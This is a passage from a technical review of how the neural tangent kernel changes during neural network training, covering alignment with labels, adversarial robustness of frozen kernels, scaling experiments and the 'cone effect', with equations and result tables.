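With several outputs, however, aligned directions don't guarantee that the whole kernel has settled. Martin and colleagues show that the network learns the strongest input-output patterns first, so the kernel grows in some directions before others. Suppose a network with two outputs must learn two patterns of strengths 2 and 1. After it has learned only the stronger one, the trace kernel on one input along each pattern is proportional to $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$. At the end of training, it is $\mathrm{diag}(3.5,2.5)$. The distance between these two kernels is 0.044, and this change happens while the loss is falling.

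### Without whitened data, the kernel turns twice

While the weights are small, they grow along the correlation between inputs and labels. For a linear target $\beta$ and inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, that direction is $\Sigma\beta$. It matches the direction of $\beta$ if the data are whitened, because $\Sigma$ is then proportional to the identity, but otherwise the two directions usually differ. For example, if the inputs have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the target weights both axes equally, then $\Sigma\beta$ is 31 degrees away from $\beta$. In such cases, the kernel first aligns with $\Sigma\beta$, then turns toward $\beta$ as the network fits the data.

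Martin and colleagues assume whitened inputs, but they expect the early alignment to occur without whitening too, because the terms that involve $\Sigma$ are negligible while the weights are small. Whitening matters in the next phase, when they predict that the kernel will grow without changing direction.

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, analysed this second turn for a two-layer linear network whose inputs have extra variance along one direction. In one of their simulations, that direction had 21 times the variance of the others and its cosine with the target was 0.3, so the early direction $\Sigma\beta$ was 64 degrees from the target. The loss plateaued, dropped sharply as the weights grew along $\Sigma\beta$, and then declined smoothly as they turned towards the target. The second turn is slow if the inputs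 have little variance along the direction still to be learned. There is no second turn if the high-variance direction is parallel or perpendicular to the target.

Atanasov and colleagues tested how much whitening matters by whitening 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to varying degrees and training a two-layer ReLU network on them. The less they whitened the images, the longer the kernel's alignment kept changing while the loss was falling, and the less accurately the final kernel reproduced the network. Even on the raw images, the final kernel still reproduced the network much better than the initial kernel did.

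In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a few smooth patterns account for most of the variance. Standard training therefore doesn't satisfy the whitening condition, and standard initial weights aren't especially small either. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) found early alignment in more realistic settings by dividing the network's output by a large constant, so the weights had to move further to fit the data. Alignment with the labels rose during a long plateau in the loss, before the loss dropped. But they measured the kernel of the last hidden layer's activations, which is only one block of the NTK. Rising alignment also doesn't show that the kernel later changes only in scale.

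A residual network trained in the standard way has no such plateau, since its loss starts to fall within the first epoch. In Fort and colleagues' switching experiment, a linear model did better the later it took over from the full network. Under silent alignment, it would have done as well as the full network if it took over at any point after the kernel aligned, even before the loss fell. Silent alignment shows that a network can learn its kernel first and then fit a linear model, but the standard image classifiers did both at once.

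### Feature change as a way to learn faster

Shan and Bordelon approached the question from the opposite end, by asking how the features should change if their only purpose were to speed up learning. Their model has a feature matrix $\Psi$, with one column per training example, and a kernel $K=\Psi^\top\Psi$. The predictions follow the kernel in the usual way, while the features follow gradient descent on the loss that the next step will produce. With $r$ for the vector of residuals, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\gamma$ for how fast the features can change,

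$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\eta K r,\qquad \frac{d\Psi}{dt}=\gamma\,\eta\,\Psi\,r\,r^\top.$$

It follows that $K+\gamma\,rr^\top$ never changes. If the outputs start at zero, then $r=-y$ at the start, and

$$K(t)=K_0+\gamma\,(yy^\top-rr^\top).$$

As the model reduces its error, the kernel grows stronger along the labels. By the time every residual has halved, the kernel has completed three quarters of its change. It ends at $K_0+\gamma yy^\top$, which is more closely aligned with the labels than the initial kernel.

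In this model, the kernel changes most at the start because the term driving its change depends on the square of the residuals, which are largest then. Unlike the model, real gradient descent doesn't take the next step into account, and in the exact equation the driving term is proportional to the residuals, not their square. The model therefore describes an ideal case, and Shan and Bordelon don't claim that it matches how the kernel actually changes.

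They give two reasons to take the model seriously. First, a deep linear network with small initial weights and $L$ hidden layers ends with a kernel proportional to $L\,yy^\top+K_0$, so depth plays the role of $\gamma$. Deeper ReLU networks also aligned more strongly in their experiments. Second, they trained a wide residual network on 100 CIFAR-10 images and rescaled its output to make its features change faster. The network aligned sooner and fitted the data faster. The model produced similar curves once they set $\gamma$ to match the network's alignment.

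Shan and Bordelon's theory of two-layer ReLU networks with $\pm1$ labels comes closer to a mechanism. When the outputs are a fraction $\phi$ of the way to the labels, the last layer's part of the kernel grows along the labels at a rate proportional to $\phi(1-\phi)$. This rate is zero before the network learns anything, highest when it is halfway to the labels, and zero again once it has fitted the data. So the kernel changes most during the fitting, which usually comes early in a run. The derivation assumes that no hidden unit switches on or off during training and that the outputs agree with the labels, on balance, from the start. Shan and Bordelon justify these assumptions with simulations and note that the argument is not yet rigorous.

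### Which causes operate in real networks?

The table sets these causes beside two others that belong to the training recipe.

| Candidate cause | What theory establishes | Evidence from standard image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking residuals | Exact under gradient flow, but the size of $K_3$ is unknown | Fits the early slowdown, but not the constant drift afterwards |
| Alignment from small weights | Proved for two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs | Standard training doesn't satisfy the conditions |
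| Pressure to learn faster | Derived in an idealized model | Similar curves in one small experiment |
| Learning-rate decay | Follows from the size of the steps | Not necessary: the kernel also slows at a constant rate |
| Weight growth under normalization | Follows from the network's insensitivity to the scale of its weights | Plausible, but not necessary |

Fort and colleagues cut the learning rate too late to cause the early slowdown in kernel change, though the cuts may have kept the kernel changing slowly afterwards. Jiang and colleagues found that large learning rates continue to raise the kernel's alignment with the labels later in training.

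Batch normalization may slow the kernel's change during training by making the weights grow. It rescales the signal entering each unit, so doubling the weights that feed the unit leaves its output unchanged. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to those weights, and every step of plain gradient descent makes them longer. Longer weights also have proportionally smaller gradients, so the angle through which a step turns the weights is inversely proportional to the square of their length. If the weights double in length, each step turns them a quarter as far, and on a smooth path the kernel velocity could fall sixteenfold.

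Weight decay works against this growth in the length of the weights. Once the two balance, the direction of the weights would change at a steady rate, which could produce a constant drift like the one in Fort and colleagues' run at a constant learning rate. But they also saw the early slowdown in a ResNet-20 without batch normalization, so this growth can't be the only cause. To find out how much it contributes, researchers would need to track the length of the weights alongside the kernel.

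## What does the kernel learn from the data?

As a network trains, the leading eigenvectors of its kernel become more aligned with the labels. Kopitkov and Indelman (2019), in *Neural Spectrum Alignment*, observed this in several fully connected networks. Throughout training, each network's output was a combination of the leading eigenvectors. This effect was much stronger in deeper networks, while width made little difference.

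In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) studied various architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Early in training, the kernel's eigenvalues became sharply more uneven, so that a few directions dominated. The kernel also grew more similar to the class labels, as measured by centred alignment.

*A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Canatar and Pehlevan, 2022) compares the trace kernel with a label kernel, which is 1 for two images of the same class and 0 otherwise. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 200 units on 10,000 MNIST digits for 3,000 epochs, reaching almost 95% test accuracy. The trace kernel moved towards the label kernel, which has only ten nonzero eigenvalues, and took on a similar low-rank structure. Most of that structure came from the last hidden layer's activations. This fits Long's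 finding that a classifier on those activations usually does nearly as well as one on all the tangent features.

### Why alignment helps

Since the residual along an eigenvector shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, alignment speeds up fitting by moving the labels onto eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Take two inputs with the same label and change their kernel from the identity to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

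The eigenvalue along the labels rises from 1 to 1.5, and after two units of time 5% of the residual remains instead of 14%. If the labels are opposite, the eigenvalue falls to 0.5 and 37% remains. The trace is 2 in every case, so the change in the kernel only redistributes learning speed. Scaling up the initial kernel can't redistribute it, which is why Shan and Bordelon found that a rescaled initial kernel still learned more slowly than the network.

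The benefit for new images comes from the same ordering. Write the target function as a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions with coefficients $a_1,a_2,\dots$, starting from the largest eigenvalue. Canatar and Pehlevan use the cumulative power,

$$C(m)=\frac{\sum_{k\le m}a_k^2}{\sum_k a_k^2},$$

which is the share of the target that the first $m$ eigenfunctions hold. If there is a large gap in the eigenvalues after the $m$th, kernel regression with a suitable number of examples learns the first $m$ components and almost nothing else. Its test error, as a share of the target, is then about $1-C(m)$. A kernel that holds 95% of the target in its top ten eigenfunctions reaches an error of about 5% once it has learned those ten. If the target were spread evenly over 1,000 eigenfunctions, the same ten would leave 99% of it unlearned.

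*Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (2025) gives a small demonstration in which a measure of the problem's effective dimension fell together with the error as a four-layer linear network trained. The kernel there comes from the network's hidden activations, not from all its gradients. In *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks*, LeJeune and Alemohammad (2023) showed that letting a linear model transform its tangent features during training amounts to a penalty that favours approximately low-rank solutions. They also qualify the usual picture of alignment for targets that the tangent features represent poorly.

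However, alignment on the training set is a weak predictor of test accuracy. Canatar and Pehlevan trained 36 variants of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and measured the alignment of each layer's activations with the labels. The last hidden layer's alignment had a correlation of 0.53 with test accuracy when measured on training images and 0.85 when measured on test images. The average alignment over all layers on test images had the highest correlation, 0.92. One network had almost perfect training alignment in its last two layers but a test accuracy of only 75.2%. Canatar and Pehlevan used activation kernels and didn't repeat the comparison for the NTK.

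### Does the effective rank rise or fall?

Li, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* that the effective rank of ResNet-18's kernel rose quickly during the first ten epochs on CIFAR-10, stayed level, and rose again after a cut in the learning rate. The low-rank structure described above suggests that it should fall during training.

The networks differ, but part of the disagreement could come from whether one subtracts the means from the kernel. Suppose the kernel for four images, two from each class, starts with 101 on the diagonal and 100 everywhere else. One direction, common to all four images, dominates, so the effective rank is 1.05. If training turns this kernel into the label kernel, the effective rank rises to 2. With the means subtracted from both kernels, the effective rank falls from 3 to 1, so the same change looks like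 concentration rather than spreading.

### Each class gets its own kernel

A trace kernel could align with the labels because every class's block aligns with all the labels, or because each block aligns mainly with its own class's labels. Shan and Bordelon used their specialization matrix to tell these cases apart. In a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units, trained on the ten MNIST classes, the diagonal entries were higher than the others, so each block had specialized. They found the same in a convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes.

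This specialization has to come from the gradients of the weights before the last layer, because the last layer's weights contribute the same matrix, the inner products of the final activations, to every class's block. An experimenter who looks only at the final activations would miss it.

### What the eigenvectors look like

Loo and colleagues visualized the top four eigenvectors of the kernel for the network's "dog" output, computed on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They used the entries of each eigenvector as weights to sum the images' tangent features, which gave a direction in weight space. They then adjusted an image until its tangent features pointed as closely as possible along that direction, or against it.

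The images from the initial kernel looked like pure noise. After 100 epochs of ordinary training, they contained something like the edges of objects but remained largely uninterpretable. After adversarial training, they clearly resembled particular classes.

The initial kernel may hold more visible structure than this suggests. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, studied infinite-width kernels, which no training has changed. They split the kernel's prediction into one piece for each eigenvector $v_i$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$,

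$$f^{(i)}(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,k(x)^\top v_i\,v_i^\top y,$$

where $k(x)$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and the training images. They then plotted how each piece responds to changes in the pixels of a photograph. On a car-against-plane task, the fourth piece seemed to follow the image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges, with similar results across architectures. Starting from a real photograph probably makes patterns easier to see than building an image from scratch, and an infinite-width kernel has none of the randomness of a finite one.

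Tsilivis and Kempe also tested each piece as a classifier on slightly altered images. Pieces with large eigenvalues tended to stay accurate. Many with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label well on ordinary images but failed on altered ones.

### Adversarial training as a test

Alignment with the labels shows that the kernel responds to the task. A sharper test is to keep the images, labels and architecture the same and change only the training signal. Adversarial training does this by minimizing the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

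$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta;w),y\big)\Big].$$

Under the limit $\epsilon=4/255$, each colour value, stored as a number from 0 to 255, can change by at most 4. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds the altered image by repeatedly stepping in the direction that raises the loss. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test images altered in this way.

Loo and colleagues found that the kernel of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 also came close to its final state within about 30 epochs. This kernel had a higher effective rank than the ordinary one, and its class blocks were less specialized. They concluded that the ordinary kernel is closer to the adversarial one than to the initial one, because the spike in velocity after the switch at epoch 50 was small compared with the change in the first epochs.

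Tsilivis and Kempe trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using both ordinary training and adversarial training with $\epsilon=8/255$. The adversarial kernel rotated further than the ordinary one, but it stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs. The learning rate was constant, so a rate cut can't explain why it stopped. The ordinary kernel kept growing, and its norm ended up orders of magnitude larger. More of the adversarial kernel's weight was also in its top 20 eigenvalues.

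Li and colleagues dispute that the two kernels diverge early. They trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, with tenfold cuts in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, and compared kernels across several training methods. The methods produced nearly the same kernel until the first cut, and the kernels became very different only after it. After that cut, effective rank also no longer distinguished robust networks from others, since ordinary training and two kinds of adversarial training gave similar values. Li and colleagues partly confirmed the lower specialization of robust networks, which had blocks with little specialization when the kernel was computed on adversarial images but not when it was computed on clean ones.

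A small kernel distance doesn't prove that two kernels are equally robust, though. The distance depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, and in Tsilivis and Kempe's fixed kernels the fragile features tended to have smaller eigenvalues. Two early kernels could therefore be close by this measure and still differ in the directions that an attacker exploits.

### Robustness inherited from the kernel

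Loo and colleagues trained centred linear models and measured their robustness directly. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at $\epsilon=4/255$, with the standard deviation over three runs for robust accuracy.

| Frozen kernel | Images used to train the linear model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | ordinary | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| Initial | adversarial | 10.5% | 6.3 ± 4.5% |
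| After 100 epochs of ordinary training | ordinary | 85.1% | 41.4 ± 9.8% |
| After 100 epochs of ordinary training | adversarial | 84.9% | 76.2 ± 1.9% |
| After 100 epochs of adversarial training | ordinary | 79.7% | 55.5 ± 1.8% |
| After 100 epochs of adversarial training | adversarial | 81.2% | 57.5 ± 1.6% |
| None (full network, adversarial training) | – | 81.6% | 51.8 ± 0.8% |

A linear model trained on the adversarial kernel without any adversarial images reached 55.5% robust accuracy, compared with 51.8% for the network the kernel came from. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 27.4% and 24.4%. Centred models do not include the network's predictions, so this robustness must come through the tangent features.

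A network given ordinary training had no robust accuracy, but a linear model on its final kernel reached 41.4%. When Loo and colleagues trained that linear model on adversarial images, it reached 76.2%, far above the full network. They have no clear explanation, but speculate that the network first learns the global structure of the task in ordinary training and then fits local details in the adversarial stage, or that adversarial training is more stable when only linear weights change.

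If this result is right, the features that ordinary training produces can support a robust classifier, and ordinary networks are fragile because of how they combine those features. This is hard to reconcile with the usual view that the features themselves are fragile. Loo and colleagues suggest that the kernels from early in training partly cause the fragility, because the final network accumulates contributions from every kernel during training and the early ones gave little robustness.

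### The frozen-kernel control

Loo and colleagues also measured robustness when they compared frozen and moving kernels by continuing training on ordinary images from an adversarially trained checkpoint at epoch 10. The checkpoint's robust accuracy was 48.7%. Training a centred linear model from there raised it to 62.1%, while training the full network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowered it to 45.0% at a learning rate of 0.0001 and to 44.4% at 0.01.

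Yet the three models were about equally accurate on ordinary images, and at the lower learning rate the kernel had moved by only 0.014. A 17-point gap in robust accuracy therefore accompanied a change so small that the kernel would look settled on most plots. Loo and colleagues conclude that the features must stay frozen to keep the kernel's full robustness.

The centred model that lost most of its ordinary accuracy when its batch normalization averages were unfrozen is another reason not to trust small kernel distances. Its kernel moved by only 0.0012, less than a tenth as far, but its robust accuracy fell to 19%.

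### Can the attacks be trusted?

A weak attack can make a model's robust accuracy look higher than it is. Loo and colleagues note that PGD was designed to fool standard networks and is unproven against centred and linearized ones.

There is a specific reason for concern with ReLU networks. The tangent features depend on which hidden units are on, so they jump when a unit switches. Take a single hidden unit that is on when the input's first coordinate is positive, and suppose that the linear model changes the unit's weight on the second coordinate by 1. This adds

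$$x_2\cdot\mathbf 1[x_1>0]$$

to the output, where the indicator is 1 when the unit is on and 0 otherwise. At $x=(0.01,\,1)$ the added term is 1, and its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero. An attack that follows gradients has no reason to touch $x_1$, but lowering it by 0.02 removes the whole term. The original network has no such jumps, because a ReLU's output passes smoothly through zero as the unit switches off. PGD may therefore miss weaknesses in the linear model that it would find in the network.

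This would inflate both the control's 62.1% and the 76.2%. It could also help explain why adversarial images built against the centred models did so little harm to the finished network. Testing with an attack that uses only the model's outputs, or with adversarial images transferred from another model, would help distinguish real robustness from a failed attack.

The 41.4% for the ordinary kernel has a standard deviation of 9.8 points over three runs, so it could easily be 30% or 50%. The 76.2% varies less, but it also comes from three runs.

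The comparison network may have been weak too. At $\epsilon=8/255$, Loo and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 35.8% robust accuracy, and the centred model on its kernel reached 49.2%. These runs showed robust overfitting, where robust accuracy peaks before the end of training. Li and colleagues report 55.2% at the same $\epsilon$ for a ResNet-18 trained with TE, a form of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting. They may have used a different attack and schedule, but part of the gain from freezing the kernel could come from reversing the overfitting.

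### Has later work repeated the result?

None of the later studies described here repeated the 76.2% experiment with attacks built for linearized models. In the nearest comparison, from the same year, Tsilivis and Kempe linearized their network at initialization and after 25 and 50 epochs, then continued adversarial training on the linear model. Training didn't collapse, but it seemed to stagnate, and the earlier they linearized, the wider the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy. The conflict with Loo and colleagues' results is smaller than it seems, since they also gained only two points from further adversarial training on a kernel that was already adversarial.

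Results on fixed kernels make some inherited robustness plausible. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared kernel classifiers with networks on image datasets including CIFAR-10, using both strong gradient attacks and attacks that need only the model's outputs. The kernel classifiers were consistently more robust than networks trained in the ordinary way, in some cases by 40 points. But these were standard kernels, such as the Gaussian and Laplace, rather than kernels learned by a network. A kernel adapted to the data kept most of the robustness at first, but further rounds of feature learning could reduce it. Loo and colleagues found instead that the ordinary kernel became more robust as training went on.

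Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved that in infinite-width NTK regression, the error under attack shrinks at the best possible rate with early stopping, but training until the model fits noisy data exactly makes it vulnerable. Loo and colleagues trained each linear model for 100 epochs, not to convergence, so some of its robustness could come from early stopping rather than from what the kernel had learned.

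Li and colleagues tested how late in a run adversarial training can start, but they didn't rerun the frozen-kernel test. They trained on ordinary images for the first part of a 200-epoch run and used TE for the rest. The last two accuracy columns show results under 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks.

| Ordinary epochs before TE | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
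|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 55.2% | 50.5% | 18,000 |
| 110 | 81.7% | 54.2% | 49.1% | 10,850 |
| 140 | 81.4% | 52.8% | 47.2% | 8,900 |
| 160 | 78.3% | 49.6% | 43.2% | 7,600 |

A network can therefore train on ordinary images for 110 of its 200 epochs and lose little more than one point of robust accuracy, so its early kernel doesn't prevent it from becoming robust later. But in these runs the kernel could change again while the network trained on adversarial images, so they can't show whether it needed to change. The 76.2% result suggests that it didn't, if that figure holds up against a stronger attack.

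## Does the kernel stop changing, or only slow down?

After the first few epochs the kernel changes slowly, but slow change over a long run can still matter. The strongest evidence that it does is in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022). The paper uses how well a kernel classifies, rather than how far it has moved, as its measure, and concludes that the kernel evolves throughout most of training. The journal version, *Empirical Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* (2023), keeps this conclusion.

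### Fitting the kernel at many moments of one run

Their main network is small, with four convolutional layers and a linear output layer. It learns to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of realistic synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. It has one output, and they trained it with squared loss on targets of $+1$ and $-1$. Using two classes keeps the kernel small enough to fit on a large training set. The experiment has four steps:

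1. Train the network on 64,000 images in batches of 200, and save the weights at many points, including several within the first epoch.
2. At each checkpoint, train a linear model on the tangent features, using all 64,000 images and the same optimizer settings as for the network.
3. Record the linear model's test error at the best moment to stop.
4. Plot that error against the number of batches the network had seen, with both axes logarithmic.

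This is centred training, so the linear model inherits no predictions from the checkpoint.

For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the extracted kernel's error stayed flat, and the network performed about as well as a linear model on its initial kernel. After that, the network outperformed the linear model, and the extracted kernel's error fell along a nearly straight line for the remaining epochs. Vyas and colleagues ended the plot at 32 epochs, when the network's training error dropped below 5%, and found no slower phase before then. On a second task, classifying house numbers in photographs as odd or even, the kernel also improved for most of training.

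Measurements taken once per epoch miss this flat start. The kernel's quality did not improve fastest in the first steps, though the kernel may have been rotating during those 140 batches without becoming better for the task.

Vyas and colleagues note that the extracted kernel's steady improvement ends as the training loss approaches zero, when its error converges to a fixed value. Their claim of steady improvement therefore covers the period when the network is still fitting its data. They chose this period because it should include anything one could reasonably call the beginning of training.

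### How steady improvement can look like a plateau

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the error of a linear model on the kernel is $0.40\,t^{-0.31}$ after $t$ epochs. The error falls by the same fraction every time $t$ doubles, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

| Epoch | Error | Fall per epoch since the previous row | Fall per doubling of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | – | – |
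| 4 | 0.26 | 0.047 | 19% |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.0075 | 19% |
| 32 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 19% |

The error on this curve at epoch 32 is only a little over half the error at epoch 4, so freezing the kernel at epoch 4 would give up all of that gain. The later improvement is easy to miss on linear axes, where the curve drops steeply and then seems to flatten at around epoch 4.

Vyas and colleagues chose logarithmic axes because researchers have found that the test loss of language models follows a power law in training time, and others have proved similar laws for kernel methods. They say their results are compatible with the earlier experiments, including those of Fort and colleagues, and change only how those experiments are interpreted.

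The kernel's improvement per epoch still slows down. In the table, it is more than twenty times faster between epochs 1 and 4 than between epochs 16 and 32. The straight line is evidence only against a sharp transition, and even that evidence is limited. The line covers less than a hundredfold range of time, from batch 140 to epoch 32, and over that range it is hard to tell a straight line from one that bends slowly.

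### Kernels frozen after a fixed amount of data

Vyas and colleagues also asked how quickly the test error falls as the number of training images $n$ grows. They fitted the curve

$$L(n)=A\left(\frac1n+\alpha\right)^{\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ allows for a floor below which the error can't go. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much a model gains from more data. The last column of the table ignores the floor.

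| Model | Exponent | Effect of ten times more data on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | falls by 51% |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | falls by 39% |
| Empirical NTK at initialization | 0.185 | falls by 35% |
| Kernel from a network trained on 16,000 images | 0.103 | falls by 21% |
| Kernel from a network trained on 64,000 images | 0.097 | falls by 20% |

(The text gives 64,000 for the last kernel, but a figure caption gives 32,000.) The network kept its advantage over the infinite-width kernel when they trained it on all the data at every step, without momentum, or to convergence instead of stopping early. On the house numbers, the exponents were 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.19 for the initial empirical kernel.

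The pretrained kernels have lower exponents than the untrained one because they have already learned from thousands of images. They can classify well from a few labels, so they have less to gain from more labels. A low exponent means that the network, which adapts its kernel to whatever data it gets, will eventually overtake any kernel frozen at a fixed sample size, even if that kernel's error is low.

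Another experiment supports this. Networks were trained on between 500 and 1,024,000 images, and each network's final kernel was then extracted and fitted to only 500 images. The more images a network had been trained on, the better its kernel did on those 500.

When they fitted a linear model with the network's final kernel to as many images as the network had trained on, it did about as well as the network. This agrees with Long's result that a classifier on the after-kernel can match the network. At least in this setting, a linear fit with the final kernel is enough to account for the network's accuracy.

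These experiments are weaker evidence against early freezing than the time experiment. A network trained on a million images could settle on its kernel in the first few epochs and still end up with a better kernel than a network trained on a thousand, because each epoch contains a thousand times as many images. The results show that no single kernel suits every dataset size, but they don't show that the kernel keeps changing within a run.

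They tested this more directly by measuring data exponents for kernels taken from a single run at initialization, after 10 epochs and after 32 epochs. The network's error fell faster with more data than the error of any of the three kernels. Fort and colleagues saw the velocity level off well before 10 epochs, so in this network the early kernel is not a substitute for the rest of training.

Vyas and colleagues repeated the data experiment with a second-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights, but the expansion also failed to reproduce the network's scaling. Theories that let the kernel change but hold a higher-order kernel constant may therefore miss part of what these networks do.

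### A model in which the kernel keeps growing

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, built a solvable model to explain why networks improve faster than their initial kernels. The model is a two-layer linear network that takes the features of the initial kernel as inputs and trains on fresh data at every step. A number $\beta$, unrelated to the exponent above, describes how hard the task is for the initial kernel. When $\beta$ is below 1, so much of the target lies along directions with small eigenvalues that no linear model with finite weights on the initial features can represent it exactly.

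With the kernel frozen, the loss in this model falls as $t^{-\beta}$. If the features can change and $\beta<1$, it falls as

$$t^{-2\beta/(1+\beta)},$$

and the kernel grows as $t^{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$ without ever levelling off. Take $\beta=0.5$. Training ten times longer then multiplies the kernel by about 2.2, and cuts the loss to 22% of its previous value, compared with 32% for a frozen kernel. For easier tasks, with $\beta$ above 1, changing the features lowers the loss but leaves the exponent as it was. Bordelon and colleagues say that real datasets usually fall on the hard side.

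The predicted exponent matched that of convolutional networks trained on a million synthetic handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5m, networks with strong feature learning followed the prediction at first, then improved faster. The model limits features to combinations of the initial ones, a limit real networks don't have.

This gives a reason for the kernel to keep changing while the network is still learning a hard task, but it doesn't fully explain the time experiment of Vyas and colleagues. In the model's approximate solution, the growing kernel speeds up the learning of every component of the target by the same factor. This changes only the kernel's scale, which hardly affects a linear model trained to its best stopping point. The error of the extracted kernels must therefore fall mostly because their shape changes.

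### The cone effect

Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found that the kernel keeps changing after the early phase, but moves only a limited distance. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and measured the kernel distance from each of the checkpoints at iterations 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 to every later checkpoint. The distance first rose and then stayed nearly constant.

A frozen kernel would have stayed at distance zero, and one that drifted steadily in one direction would have kept moving away. This pattern is called the cone effect because the matrices within a fixed angle of a central direction form a cone.

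A simple picture reproduces both the rise and the plateau. Suppose that every late kernel makes the same angle $\theta$ with a fixed central direction, and that the part of the kernel pointing sideways gradually forgets where it used to point. Once two checkpoints are far enough apart for their sideways parts to be unrelated, the cosine between the kernels is $\cos^2\theta$, so

$$S=1-\cos^2\theta=\sin^2\theta.$$

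For an angle of 15 degrees the distance levels off at 0.067, however long training continues.

The plateau is evidence against one version of the idea that the kernel only slows down, in which it turns through an equal angle in a constant direction each time the number of iterations doubles. In that case, its distance from the kernel at iteration 2,000 would roughly quadruple between iterations 4,000 and 8,000 and keep rising long afterwards. The plateau suggests instead that the kernel stopped moving in a consistent direction and began to wander within limits.

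The kernel distance doesn't show whether this movement is useful. Random batches at a high learning rate could move the kernel back and forth without improving it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a switching experiment like the one by Fort and colleagues. They trained each network normally up to iteration $t$, switched to linearized training, and stopped at iteration 10,000, which is about 26 epochs. Test accuracy generally rose with $t$, especially for switches after iteration 2,000. They concluded that movement inside the cone gives the network an advantage over a frozen kernel.

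The conclusion is plausible, but inherited predictions favour late switches here too, and a later switch leaves less linearized training. A centred version would measure only the kernel's quality, as the experiment on dogs and horses did.

The group's two papers also place the start of the cone at different times. The workshop paper puts the end of the early phase at about iteration 2,000. In the longer version, Zhou and colleagues place the kernel's transition in ResNet-20 between iterations 100 and 500. The papers plot the same distance in different ways, and the boundary between the phases is evidently not sharp enough to appear at the same iteration in both.

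### A run without two phases

In the workshop paper, Zhou and colleagues report a counterexample to their own account. When they trained LeNet on MNIST handwritten digits, the kernel kept evolving throughout training, with no clear division into a fast phase and a confined one. They say that neither the cone effect nor the two-phase description is universal, and leave the cause to future work. The longer version of the paper covers only VGG-16 and ResNet-20.

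LeNet on MNIST was also the exception in the spawning test by Frankle and colleagues, where even copies made at initialization ended up in the same basin. Zhou and colleagues followed the same training procedures, and their LeNet kernel showed no sign of settling, though it should have been the most stable of all if a settled basin went together with a settled kernel. The link between basin and kernel in ResNet-20 may therefore depend on the network and the task.

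### Distance and performance measure different things

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing different quantities.

| Study | Quantity measured | Network and data | After the early phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and colleagues | velocity, and accuracy after a switch to linearized training | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | the kernel moves slowly, and later switches give lower error |
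| Loo and colleagues | velocity, and distance to the final kernel | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | the kernel is close to its final state by about epoch 30 |
| Vyas and colleagues | test error of a linear model on the kernel | small convolutional network, two classes of CIFAR-5m | error falls steadily until the network has nearly fitted its data |
| Zhou and colleagues | distance from reference checkpoints, and accuracy after a switch | VGG-16 and ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | the kernel moves within a cone, and later switches give higher accuracy |

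Fort and colleagues never measured a kernel velocity of zero, so their data fit a kernel that slows down better than one that stops.

A kernel's quality can change a lot even when the kernel distance is small, because that distance gives almost no weight to directions with small eigenvalues. In the adversarial experiments of Loo and colleagues, a distance of only 0.014 came with a large loss of robustness.

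Learning does seem to move towards directions with small eigenvalues. In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) measure where in the kernel's spectrum a network is learning at a given moment. They divide each eigenvalue by the trace and average the results, weighting each one by the share of the squared residual along its eigenvector. If a kernel has eigenvalues 9 and 1, this average is 0.9 when all the error lies along the first eigenvector and 0.1 when it all lies along the second. The average fell by orders of magnitude during training in small language models and in networks that predict the next pixel of an image, so the error left late in a run lies mostly along directions with small eigenvalues.

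Nikolaou and colleagues also found that the trace of the kernel rose throughout training, but stayed constant when they froze every layer except the last. The kernel distance doesn't measure this growth. They estimate that the growth offsets roughly a factor of ten of the slowdown from learning along weaker directions. In some runs the average also dropped suddenly. They interpret these drops as the network reorganizing its representations, but they didn't test this.

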